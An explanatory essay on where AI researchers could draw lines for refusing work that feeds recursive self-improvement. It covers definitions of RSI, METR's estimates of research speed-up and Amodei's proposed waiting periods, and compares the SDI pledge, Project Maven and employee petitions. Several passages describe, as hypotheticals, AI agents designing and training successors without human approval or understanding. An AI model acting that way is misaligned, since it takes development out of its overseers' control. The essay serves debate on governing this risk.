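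OpenAI had published figures a few days earlier on how AI was speeding up the company's research. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company's chief scientist, Pachocki, called at the same time for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Employees of several AI companies had asked in July for ways to pace automated AI development. Outside the industry, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, wanted companies to limit recursive self-improvement (RSI) at once. Brakel (2026), in *Statement*, repeated the demand on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 open letter, and wanted the limit to last until research had made RSI safe.

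The people working on recursive self-improvement (RSI) and the people trying to stop it agree that it is dangerous, which is rare in arguments about AI. RSI also looks like a focal point in Schelling's sense, a line people could settle on without negotiating, because nobody can say what level of capability is too high, but whether an AI built a system sounds like a yes-or-no question.

### Four definitions

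The first definition comes from a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, where Chinese and Western scientists called for a ban on AI systems that could copy or improve themselves without "explicit human approval and assistance". The second is in the *Statement on RSI 2026* (AI Safety Connect, 2026), which AI Safety Connect, the French centre CeSIA and The Future Society published two and a half years later, during the UN General Assembly. The third is in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (Future of Life Institute, 2026). The fourth is from the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as described in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026).

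| | What the AI does | What people do | How much is too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing scientists, March 2024 | Copies or improves itself, or creates a system at least as able | Fail to approve, or fail to assist | Any amount |
| AI Safety Connect and partners, September 2026 | "Improves itself" | Not stated | For governments to decide |
| Future of Life Institute, November 2026 | "Can build itself" | Not stated | Not stated |
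| Anthropic, July 2026 | Plausibly causes faster progress by automating research | Not stated | Twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much |

Taken literally, the word "itself" exempts everybody. An agent at Anthropic that writes training code is helping to build a different model and leaves its own weights unchanged. The Beijing scientists closed this gap by including new systems of similar or greater ability. The two later statements are surely meant to cover successors too, and Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, speaks of AI systems that "autonomously improve themselves or build their own successors". His word "autonomously" excludes everything that companies admit to doing today.

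The Beijing wording also concerns what a system is *able* to do. On a strict reading, it would forbid a system that could build its successor if allowed to, even if nobody ever allowed it. A researcher who adopted this reading would have to do all the testing that a capability line requires. On a looser reading, the wording forbids only allowing a system to build its successor, so she would only need to know who approved the work.

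The September signatories refer to "this RSI threshold", but no such threshold exists yet, and they ask governments to establish one. They object that companies "set, measure, and judge their own limits", and want a common limit that outsiders can verify. The request is sensible, but it gives researchers no threshold to apply until governments set one.

Anthropic's threshold doesn't mention approval or autonomy. Suppose the engineers at one company approve every step their agents take, and progress there runs at four times the old pace. That company has crossed Anthropic's line but kept to the Beijing rule. If a second company lets an agent spend two years building a slightly better successor without human help or approval, it has broken the Beijing rule but is nowhere near Anthropic's line. People who say they oppose RSI may be worried about either company, so a pledge that used only that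 term would leave unclear which kind of work it covered.

### From code completion to an unaided successor

In a second essay at the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law for frontier companies with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent "full" RSI, and a general pacing of the frontier. He complained that people treat RSI as something that either happens or doesn't, when it covers a broad range of activities. The range runs roughly like this:

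1. A model completes the line of code that an engineer is typing.
2. Models write most of the code, and engineers review it.
3. Agents run experiments. They launch training runs, watch them, fix faults and report the results.
4. Agents choose which questions to investigate.
5. A model designs and trains its successor without human help, and the successor does the same.

The industry passed the first stage years ago. The second is close to complete at Anthropic, where Claude writes over 90% of the code, according to the Future of Life Institute's account of the company's securities filing. The institute takes this as proof that the recursive loop is "in full swing". The figure isn't enough by itself to prove that, because it measures how much of the code Claude writes, not who decides what to build or how much faster the work goes.

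OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measured the third stage using research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In October, agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks researchers gave them, up from 23% in March. They completed 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Some researchers still rely very heavily on agents. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports bills of up to $23,000 a day.

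People still handle most of the fourth stage. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier post with the same main title, that it had built an automated "research intern". The intern can do well-defined tasks under direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028, though it added that rapid RSI is not "necessarily an outcome we should pursue". Nobody has reached the fifth stage. Amodei thinks AI may soon be capable of it, and that it would be dangerous for any company to try.

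A line drawn partway along this range could become outdated quickly. In March, "agents complete half of the short research tasks" would have seemed a distant limit. By October, OpenAI was four percentage points away from it.

### How much faster the research goes

Companies publish many figures on how much they use AI, but few on what they gain from it. OpenAI's agents, for example, ran for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day a human researcher worked. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this figure counts running time, which may not produce any discoveries. Staff surveys have been little better. METR (2026) found that the survey Anthropic relied on in its February risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the small sample and how the questions were asked.

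METR then tried to measure the gain directly. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies mainly on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. METR compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose from March 2024 until then:

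speed-up = points gained per year since October 2025 ÷ points gained per year before

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. That could mean that Anthropic's older scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

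METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, as Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports. The Future of Life Institute cites METR for the claim that the pursuit of RSI has sped up development "by a factor of nearly 2x". That credits AI with the whole increase. If AI caused 80% of a rise from 1 to 1.9, it would have produced a factor of about 1.7 alone:

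1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

The correction is small next to the uncertainty in METR's estimate. Outsiders can't reduce that uncertainty, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details could speed up other developers.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, argues that the individual researchers must have sped up far more than the models have. Capability grows both from better methods and from more computation. Suppose methods used to add 2 points a year and computation 1, for a total of 3. To double the total to 6 while computation still adds 1, methods have to add 5, which is 2.5 times as much as before. If the two had contributed equally, methods would have to add 3 times as much. Researchers also need computation to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally:

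research output = √(labour × computation for experiments)

Under this formula, doubling output with the same computation takes 4 times the labour, and tripling it takes 9 times. After also allowing for good ideas getting harder to find, she arrives at roughly tenfold, though she calls the figure very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

A gain that large would require much more than fast coding. An engineer who spends half his day writing code can at most double his output if an agent does all of it instantly, because the rest of his work takes as long as before. A tenfold gain would require agents to do nine tenths of his work. OpenAI's figures suggest that agents are still some way from that, though they come from a different company and cover only unaided work. Either Anthropic's models help with much more than code, or Cotra's formula or METR's estimate is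 too high.

### Refusing when no human approves

The easiest line to agree on is at the far end of the range, where researchers would refuse to work on any system that builds its successor without human approval. This resembles the line drawn at creating a mirror organism. Nobody has built such an AI system, and slower, supervised research could provide most of the benefits. Amodei opposes full recursive self-improvement, so a researcher at Anthropic could adopt this line without contradicting her chief executive.

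She could probably also keep it without changing anything she does. A company would comply if agents did all the research and a manager clicked "approve" at the end. OpenAI's list of decisions that people still make is short. If agents did everything else ten times faster, human approval would remain in place but do little to slow the loop.

The line works better if the researcher applies it to a request instead of to the finished system. Someone has to write the software that lets agents launch training runs without human approval, and the engineer given that task knows what it is for. The company will presumably remove approvals gradually, starting with small experiments, so she would do well to name a size above which a person must always approve the run.

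### Refusing to approve what nobody understands

Amodei describes full RSI as happening without human "intervention and understanding". A stricter cut-off would therefore apply once people no longer understand the work, even if they still approve it. This is closer to the danger he and the critics describe, because a reviewer who can't understand a change can't tell whether it is harmful.

An individual researcher can apply part of this cut-off today by refusing to approve any change to a training run that she could not explain to a colleague. She doesn't need the company's data or a forecast to do this, and she knows better than anyone whether she understands the change.

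Time is the main obstacle. At OpenAI's average of 3.1 agent workdays for each human one, a researcher who spent the whole day reviewing would have about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work. Much of that hour is waiting or failed attempts, so the comparison is rough, but the ratio is rising. Understanding also comes in degrees. Researchers have always adopted training methods because they worked, often without knowing why, and the rule would have to allow that or forbid much of ordinary machine learning. And if a researcher refuses a change, her employer can give it to someone less strict or to another model.

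### Refusing above a measured speed-up

Anthropic's threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress, best matches the concern about runaway progress. It would also apply to a company that kept people in the loop only for show.

Experts disagree on whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. The company warned in its securities filing, around the start of November, that it "may imminently meet" it. Cotra read METR's report the same week and concluded that Anthropic already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from as early as July had crossed the company's early warning threshold, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. The threshold is a speed-up of 2, and METR's interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the data are consistent with either answer. The wording is also unclear,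 because a total speed-up of 2 might be enough if AI plausibly explains it, or AI might have to produce the full doubling alone.

An employee who had promised to stop at a doubling would need about a year of the company's private scores and a statistical method that her colleagues accepted. METR needed eleven weeks with special access. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a later METR report (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its title that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". In practice she would have to wait for METR or Anthropic to announce the result, and by then the faster research would have been under way for months.

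### Refusing to use a new model straight away

Amodei proposes that after a company finishes a significantly more capable frontier model, it should have to wait a set time before using that model to make future frontier models more capable. The law would set the wait at perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for now, as an experiment, and may extend it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the choice of 14 days partly to competitive pressure. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to work on security and alignment. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reports that Amodei called that delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely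 more than a few months apart.

A waiting period is a rule in Kaplow's sense, because anyone can check compliance by counting days. Suppose a company finishes a new frontier model every 70 days. With a 14-day wait, its capability researchers could use the newest model for 56 of those days. With a 60-day wait they could use it for 10, and with a 90-day wait they would always be using an older one.

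They would keep working, though, and the older model might be nearly as good. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a mathematical model of accelerating research built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait after each new AI model delayed superintelligence by 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. In his September essay, Amodei had hoped that pacing might provide an extra year or two. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculated a longer delay of 84 days for the 14-day wait by assuming six more generations of models and no progress during each wait. He still found the offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless, and he thinks Anthropic should stop whether or not its competitors do.

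The terms also leave some room for relabelling. The proposed law would apply to models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a company might avoid it by improving its models in small steps, unless the law fixed a comparison date, as OpenAI's biology threshold does. Anthropic's own wait starts "after training", so someone would have to decide whether researchers may use an unfinished version before then. The wait covers only research aimed at capability. Safety and security teams can use the model at once, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*. That exemption makes sense because defenders benefit from a head start, but it makes the rule depend on what a team calls its project.

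A researcher could set her own number instead of accepting her employer's. For example, she could decide not to use any frontier model for capability work until 60 days after its training ended, a rule she could follow with a calendar. This would slow her own work slightly and have little effect on the company's.

| Test | No human approves | Approval without understanding | Speed-up of two | Waiting period |
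|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known in advance | Yes | Yes, as a personal rule | The number is, the result isn't | Yes |
| Decidable at the desk | Yes | Yes, for her own approvals | No | Yes, if she knows when training ended |
| Shared by peers | Largely | No | No | Only at Anthropic so far |
| Fitted to the harm | Forbids too little | Fairly well | Well | Weakly; it delays the work |
| Hard to relabel around | No; one signature is enough | No; someone else can approve | Fairly, but analysts can dispute it | Partly; safety work is exempt |
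| Lasting | Yes | Yes, but harder to keep each year | Doubtful | Yes, if regulators lengthen it |

### Refusing a tool in daily use

Nobody depends on mirror organisms, but researchers at AI companies use coding agents all day, often several at once. If Cotra's tenfold estimate is roughly right, a researcher who gave them up would get about a tenth as much done as her colleagues and would probably not keep her job for long. She would not avoid contributing to RSI either, because agents have written most of the code her work builds on.

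A blanket refusal to use AI in AI research is therefore possible mainly for people who are prepared to leave. Those who stay can realistically refuse requests that move the company further along the range, such as requests to remove a requirement for a human signature, approve a change they can't explain, or put a new model to work before an agreed date. They could also decline to train models to do AI research. A company that wants agents to do this research has to give them practice at it, and exercises in improving a training script are as easy to recognize as exercises in breaking into servers.

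Colleagues could agree on any of these rules more easily than on a promise to oppose recursive self-improvement. But all of the rules would still allow considerable acceleration of AI development, because an agent that gets better at ordinary programming also gets better at the programming used to build AI.

### The five researchers and the loop

Amodei mentions making the arithmetic on AI chips more efficient as an example of "mundane and unremarkable" work that companies have long given to models. The engineer who speeds up training code does similar work every day. No proposed line would stop him from using an agent for it, even though his savings go directly into the next model. The rule about understanding fits his job better than most, and he can relax it a little when a faster piece of code should give the same output as the slower one, because a test can compare the two even if he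 can't follow every step. He should still insist on understanding changes meant to alter what the model learns.

The builder of practice tasks has the clearest choice of the five. She can refuse to write exercises in AI research, and her manager would find it hard to disguise such a request. She may also be using the current model to write exercises for the next one, which would make her part of the loop in which AI builds AI, whatever the exercises are about. During a waiting period, she would have to write them with an older model.

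The evaluator can keep measuring how well models do research, and because this is safety work, he can use a new model in his tests during the wait. But a company could train models on a good test of research ability, so he could ask it for an assurance that it won't do this before he hands over his tasks.

The alignment researcher is exempt from the 14-day wait if her project counts as safety work. The exemption depends on her aim, but her method also makes models more useful, so she could be using the newest model to improve the next one from the first day. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated alignment researcher, which would make her position harder still, because she couldn't help build one without helping build the other.

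The protein scientist may well use a coding agent to write his training scripts, so an AI is literally helping him build an AI. But the process doesn't repeat, because a model that designs proteins can't write the code for its successor. He has nothing to refuse under any of the four cut-offs, unless the agent's developer asks him to turn his scripts into practice tasks.

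## Lines drawn at the researcher's own part: sponsor, project and contribution

All the lines discussed so far require a researcher to define something about the technology, such as how capable a model is or how general a method is. Scientists who refused work in the past often named a sponsor whose money they would not take, or a job they would not do, without defining the dangerous technology.

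### Refusing the money

In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to defend the United States against nuclear missiles, partly with weapons in space. Critics called it Star Wars. In spring 1985 its research office began recruiting university scientists and soon received about 3,000 inquiries. Physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois responded with a pledge "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", according to the text on the American Physical Society's website.

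A professor could apply the pledge by reading the funder's name on an application, without deciding whether a better laser was a weapon. The pledge also fit the harm the organizers wanted to prevent. They believed that the government was seeking out prestigious institutions to win support in Congress, and the Cornell physicist David Mermin told Physics Today that every application carried an endorsement no disclaimer could neutralize. If he was right, taking the money did harm whatever the research topic.

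The pledge spread quickly among physicists. By October 1985 it had reached more than 40 campuses, according to the Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand*. At Princeton, a majority of the physics and mathematics faculties signed, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’*. Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* reported that by May 1986 the organizers had signed up 3,700 faculty members, 2,800 graduate students and majorities in 59 physics departments. Some engineers were more open to SDI work. The head of electrical engineering at Cornell told Physics Today in 1985 that between a fifth and a quarter of the faculty had shown some interest in SDI contracts.

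Many physicists disliked the SDI programme but did not object to the science. In a poll of 549 physicists, 62% opposed deploying SDI systems and 23% were in favour, but they supported basic laboratory research on SDI by 77% to 21%. A signer could still do the same laser experiment with another agency's money and publish the results, which SDI's engineers could read.

The pledge's effect is hard to separate from other influences on the programme. John Kogut, one of its organizers, told The Christian Science Monitor that he hoped to slow the programme's growth until Congress reconsidered it (*Scientists lining up for and against Reagan's 'star wars'*). For 1987, Congress provided $3.5 billion of the $5.35 billion that Reagan had requested, according to Physics Today, but members of Congress also had doubts about the cost and about arms control. Simon Worden, an assistant to the head of SDI,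 replied to the petitions that very little SDI research was basic research. Military contractors could continue the work without the professors, although the programme would lose the prestige of their participation.

Scientists at government and industrial laboratories chose not to make a pledge. They had little control over where their funding came from, so for some of them refusing SDI money would have meant resigning. They wrote to Congress instead, asking it to limit SDI to exploratory research. The Christian Science Monitor's *‘Star wars’ under the gun* reported more than 1,600 signatures, many from people working on SDI at the time. An AI company's employees are in much the same position as these scientists, because their employer is their only sponsor, whereas a professor who turned down an SDI grant kept her salary.

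The professors' pledge drew criticism even from people who shared their view of SDI. Ruina, in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, was deeply concerned about the programme's goals but urged extreme caution about restraining university research or putting pressure on colleagues. The pledge was a personal promise that left other people free to take SDI money, but some opponents at Cornell had first wanted to ban SDI research from the campus. A university vice-president thought they gave this up because it would have set a dangerous precedent.

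### Refusing the customer or the use

In 2018, Google employees objected to having the Pentagon as a customer. The company had a contract for Project Maven, which used AI to pick out vehicles and other objects in drone video. Several thousand employees signed a letter asking Google to stay out of the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. In June, Google said it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, and in February 2025 Google dropped the ban on weapons from its principles.

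In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute launched a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack people without a human decision. About 2,400 individuals and more than 160 organizations promised at the start to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of such weapons. The pledge clearly covers an engineer who programs a drone to pick its own targets, but it is less clear whether a researcher "supports" these weapons by publishing a better way to recognize people in photographs. The money test of the 1980s avoided this problem because it depended on whether a scientist took SDI funds.

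The dispute over military AI returned in February 2026, when the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models without the company's bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* reported Amodei's reply that Anthropic could not comply. The Pentagon then designated the company a "supply chain risk".

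Employees of Google and OpenAI responded with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". It urged their leaders to keep refusing permission for "domestic mass surveillance and autonomously killing people without human oversight", according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. The Decoder counted about 225 signatures early on, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later reported nearly a thousand. The signers accused the Pentagon of trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the others would give in. They wrote that this would work only "if none of us know where the others stand", as quoted in Reece (2026), *Open letter from employees of Google and OpenAI in support of Anthropic*. Their reasoning resembles Schelling's on coordination, and they wanted everyone who might have to refuse such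 work to know where the line was.

But they were asking executives to refuse, and did not promise to stop work themselves. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that week that his company would also keep its models out of autonomous weapons. He was already negotiating with the Pentagon, and announced a deal within hours of Anthropic's talks collapsing, according to the news site Hvylya's summary of an article in *The Atlantic*. Fortune (2026) reported in March that at least one employee, Caitlin Kalinowski, had left OpenAI over the controversy.

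### Why these lines miss general capability

Drawing the line at the sponsor or the use works best when the objectionable work has its own budget, as SDI did, or its own contract, as Maven did, or its own team. But a frontier company trains a general model once and sells access to all kinds of customers. Ordinary businesses were also using the models in the Pentagon dispute to write software. An OpenAI engineer could agree with all of "We Will Not Be Divided" and still spend all his working time making models more capable.

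The skills don't divide along these lines either. An agency that wants to watch a whole population needs a model that can read and connect millions of records, and so does an auditor looking for fraud. A rule about use can keep the model from the agency, but the next customer, or a thief who steals the weights, could still use the skill.

Most employees also can't see how their company's models are used. The people who negotiate a contract know what it permits, but an engineer has to take their word for it, and a small change in wording could permit a use that had been forbidden.

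To cover general capability, a researcher could refuse sponsorship from any company that is trying to build superintelligence, whether it comes as a job, a grant or free computing time. This rule is as easy to apply as the SDI pledge, and some researchers already avoid such companies. But she would also have to turn down safety work there, and she could still publish a training method that all of these companies could use. Someone who already works at one would have to leave to adopt the rule.

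### Causing, contributing and knowing

A researcher who stays has to decide how much she may contribute to work she considers dangerous. Philosophers have studied similar problems as questions of complicity, which means sharing in someone else's wrongdoing.

Many people would first ask whether their own work makes a difference. If the engineer who speeds up training code refuses a task, the company can give it to a colleague or an AI agent, and the next model may arrive a day late or on time. On this view, he makes almost no difference, and neither does anyone else at the company.

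In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz rejects this reasoning. He holds people accountable for what a group does when they intend to do their part in it, however little their own part changes. His example is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945. More than a thousand aircraft took part, so the city would have burned just as badly without any one of them. If people were responsible only for the difference they made, hardly anyone aboard would have been responsible for the destruction.

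The engineer intends to do his part in building the next model, so Kutz would not excuse him on the grounds that someone else could replace him. But a bomber crew knew that their joint project was to bomb a city, whereas the engineer's is to build a general-purpose model, and he does not intend any of the crimes that somebody may commit with it. Under Kutz's theory, he shares responsibility for building the model, but the theory does not settle whether building it is wrong.

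Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), put more weight on contribution and knowledge. Someone can be complicit, in their view, without sharing the wrongdoer's aim. It is enough that she voluntarily contributes to the wrong and knows, or should know, that she is contributing. Her act doesn't have to be necessary in the event. It can count as a contribution if it would have been necessary had things gone somewhat differently, for example if the colleague who could have replaced her had also refused. They sum up how much blame she deserves roughly as follows:

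blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility covers how freely the contributor acted and how much she knew, and badness is how bad the wrong itself is. Nobody can measure these quantities, but the way they are combined matters. If she could not have known what she was helping with, her responsibility is close to zero, and so is the whole sum. If she knew but did not share the wrongdoer's purpose, the second term is zero, but the first can still be large if the outcome is very bad, even when her contribution is very small.

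This fits the engineer well. He does not want anyone to attack a hospital, and his 10% saving is a small contribution to a model that might help someone do it. But he would struggle to claim that he could not have known about the risk. At Anthropic, for instance, most employees receive at least a redacted version of its report on the risks of its models. He knows of a risk rather than a particular crime, which reduces his responsibility but does not remove it.

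Neither theory gives him a line for deciding when to refuse. Both help people judge a contribution whose consequences they already know, so they work like Kaplow's standards. Contribution and knowledge also come in degrees, so he would have to pick a cut-off himself.

### A list of forbidden assistance

MIRI's draft agreement covers a very broad range of contributions. Under paragraph 4 of Article VIII, countries must not "assist, encourage, or share" banned research. Scher and colleagues list the forms this can take: funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing, providing controlled tools or chips, and facilitating collaboration.

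The list is long because a company could otherwise split a project between countries, with its headquarters in one, a researcher in a second, and the chips she operates in a third. Each government could then say that the research was happening somewhere else. With the list in force, each government would have to stop the part on its own territory.

A researcher who adopted the list as a personal rule could easily recognize most of these activities, such as teaching a course or reviewing a grant. But she would have to know which research was banned, and outside an agreement nobody has decided that. If she read the ban broadly, she could not teach students how to train a network efficiently, or run the computer cluster where a colleague did so. The paragraph also contains no exception for people who don't know what they are helping with, whom Lepora and Goodin would excuse. The omission may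 be reasonable for governments, which can investigate, but a technician who keeps a data centre running usually can't.

### Who works on a training run?

Between making a particular difference and giving any help at all, there is an ordinary idea of working on a project. For a large training run, even this is hard to pin down. The developers' own lists of contributors, which Scher and colleagues collected to estimate the size of the field, vary widely:

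| Model | Listed contributors or authors |
|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 (Google) | 1,135 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 559 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 470 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 199 |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 177 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | 168 |

Google's team was probably larger than Moonshot's, but the companies may also differ in whom they credit. A much smaller group may matter most. David Luan, then head of an AI laboratory at Amazon, estimated that he would trust fewer than 150 people with an enormous computing budget to develop a frontier model.

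People contribute to a training run in different ways. Some choose its settings and watch it day by day. Others maintain a code library used by this run and hundreds of smaller runs, or clean text that will go into several models. Evaluators test early versions, and the company may use their results to decide what to train next. Models now do some of this work too. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that they were doing more of it every month, including optimizing code and designing experiments. As models take over more of the work, a smaller share of the contributions comes from anyone who could refuse.

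A researcher could draw a workable line by refusing any task that would disappear if the company cancelled a particular training run. This would rule out adjusting the run's settings but allow maintaining a shared library, and the researcher wouldn't have to guess what the model will be able to do. But a manager could get around the line by moving a task into the shared library, and the line would always permit the most widely useful work, which may speed up progress the most.

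People who maintain shared infrastructure can sometimes tell who it is for. In 2018 nine Google engineers refused to build an "air gap", which keeps sensitive data on physically separate machines. They refused because Google needed it to win secret military contracts, even though the feature contained no AI and would have made customers' data safer. They could tell who it was for because it mainly suited one kind of customer, which is seldom true of faster training code.

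| Test | Sponsor | Forbidden use | Work made for one run | Any contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known in advance | Yes | Yes, if the company publishes it | Yes | No |
| Decidable at the desk | Yes | Only near the customer | Usually | No |
| Shared by peers | It was among physicists in the 1980s | Widely, for the two uses in the 2026 letter | Not yet | No |
| Fitted to the harm | Well only if the money itself does harm | Well for that use, badly for general capability | Partly; it misses shared tools | Forbids far too much |
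| Hard to relabel around | Fairly; money can arrive through another office | No; contracts can be reworded | No; tasks can move to shared code | Yes |
| Lasting | As long as the sponsor exists | Until the company changes its policy | Yes, but people must choose the runs | Yes |

### A stoppage that starts when enough people sign

A proposal from May 2026 would have many researchers stop work together temporarily, so they would not need to draw some of these distinctions. A survey would first establish the conditions under which they might be willing to act. Employees of frontier companies could then sign a conditional pledge on a website. If enough of their peers across all the companies signed, each would stop working on advancing AI models for "at least K months", with K still to be chosen. The suggested companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.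 The proposer could not lead the project and invited others to take it up.

The trigger is the best part of the idea. In Schelling's account of spontaneous revolt, each person holds back for fear of acting alone. Here nobody has to go first, because a signature commits the signer to nothing until enough people have signed. The website would show how many people had signed at each company without naming the company, for example 27 at one and 98 at another. This would protect signers but also keep a researcher at OpenAI from seeing whether people at Google had signed too. The website would also have to confirm that signers worked where they said, and the proposer knew of no risk-free way to check a work email address.

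Once the stoppage began, signers could do "anything other than work to advance AI capabilities". They could take a holiday, a sabbatical or unpaid leave, walk out against company policy, or come to work and refuse everything except safety projects.

Signers who stayed at home would certainly comply, but those who came in to do safety work would face the alignment researcher's problem, since a method that makes models more obedient can also make them more useful. For a few months, signers could avoid this problem by stopping all work, including work that was probably harmless. They could not do that for a whole career, so a permanent refusal needs a sharper line than a temporary stoppage.

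One reader worried that progress might depend more on computing power and data than on researchers, in which case a walkout would not slow it much. The proposer thought companies still needed their researchers but agreed that researchers might not be able to have a major impact for much longer. The same reader wanted a stronger pledge that explicitly called on signers to do safety work, ideally on keeping models' reasoning readable.

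The reader also calculated how soon companies with less trustworthy safety practices could catch up. The best model at the time scored 160 on Epoch AI's capability index, and Meta's best scored 155. At a rate of 13.6 points a year, Meta would close the gap in about four and a half months:

(160 − 155) ÷ 13.6 ≈ 0.37 years

The reader estimated a lag of two to five months for such companies, after adjusting for each model's release date. A year-long stoppage would therefore need researchers at Meta and xAI to join. The proposer had listed both companies for this reason, but their staff might still not sign.

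The biologists who gave up on mirror life inspired the proposal, but hardly any of them made a living trying to build it. AI researchers who walked out could lose their jobs. An engineer in the United States on an H-1B work visa would then have 60 days to find another sponsor, and a researcher in China might face worse than dismissal.

### What employees did sign

Two months later, many AI employees did sign a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier", but it required much less of them, and nobody promised to refuse, slow down or stop anything. In the statement, which appeared on 28 July 2026, the signers warned that automated AI research might accelerate development beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to back international work on technical tools and governance that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier" of such research.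 Fortune (2026) described this as a request for tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary.

That evening akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the public list, which had 1,134 names: 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and a few from smaller companies. The total later reached at least 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison. The signers included Amodei, Pachocki, Kaplan and Joseph, who direct much of the work they wanted the option to slow. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduced a count in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These percentages are rough, because the staff totals came from LinkedIn and included people in every kind of job.

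Signing the statement was unusually safe. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, and that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 people signed anonymously. A pledge to walk out against an employer's wishes would presumably attract fewer names.

Seventy signers added public comments, and several had reservations:

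- Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet.
- Danny Sawyer of Google thought that an attempt to pace AI could do more harm than good without proper care, and signed so that any attempt would at least be well planned.
- Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take, and hoped they would not be "expansive or excessive".
- Luke Drago of Thinking Machines warned that many proposals for a slowdown would concentrate power in a few hands.
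- Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced.
- Dawn Song of Meta called deliberate pacing "heavy-handed" and warned against arbitrary thresholds.
- Lauren Deason, also of Meta, wanted much more clarity about what pacing the frontier would mean.

These people could hardly have agreed on a line for refusing work. They could all sign the statement because it left open when to slow down, by how much and who would decide. Nate Soares of MIRI complained about this vagueness and wanted the signers to write that society may need the option to stop before automated research gets out of control. Mowshowitz agreed on the substance but thought that many of them would not have signed a statement with the word "stop" in it.

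Critics also accused the signers of ulterior motives, such as wanting regulation that would protect their companies. Robert O'Callahan, an engineer at Google, answered that he had signed because he agreed with the statement, and that he believed the signers he knew were sincere (O'Callahan (2026), in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*). Even if he is right, the signatures show little about refusal. The signers said that competition kept any one company from slowing down alone, and somebody who believes that can consistently ask for a collective slowdown while continuing to train models. The SDI laboratory scientists did much the same when they asked Congress to limit the programme that employed some of them.

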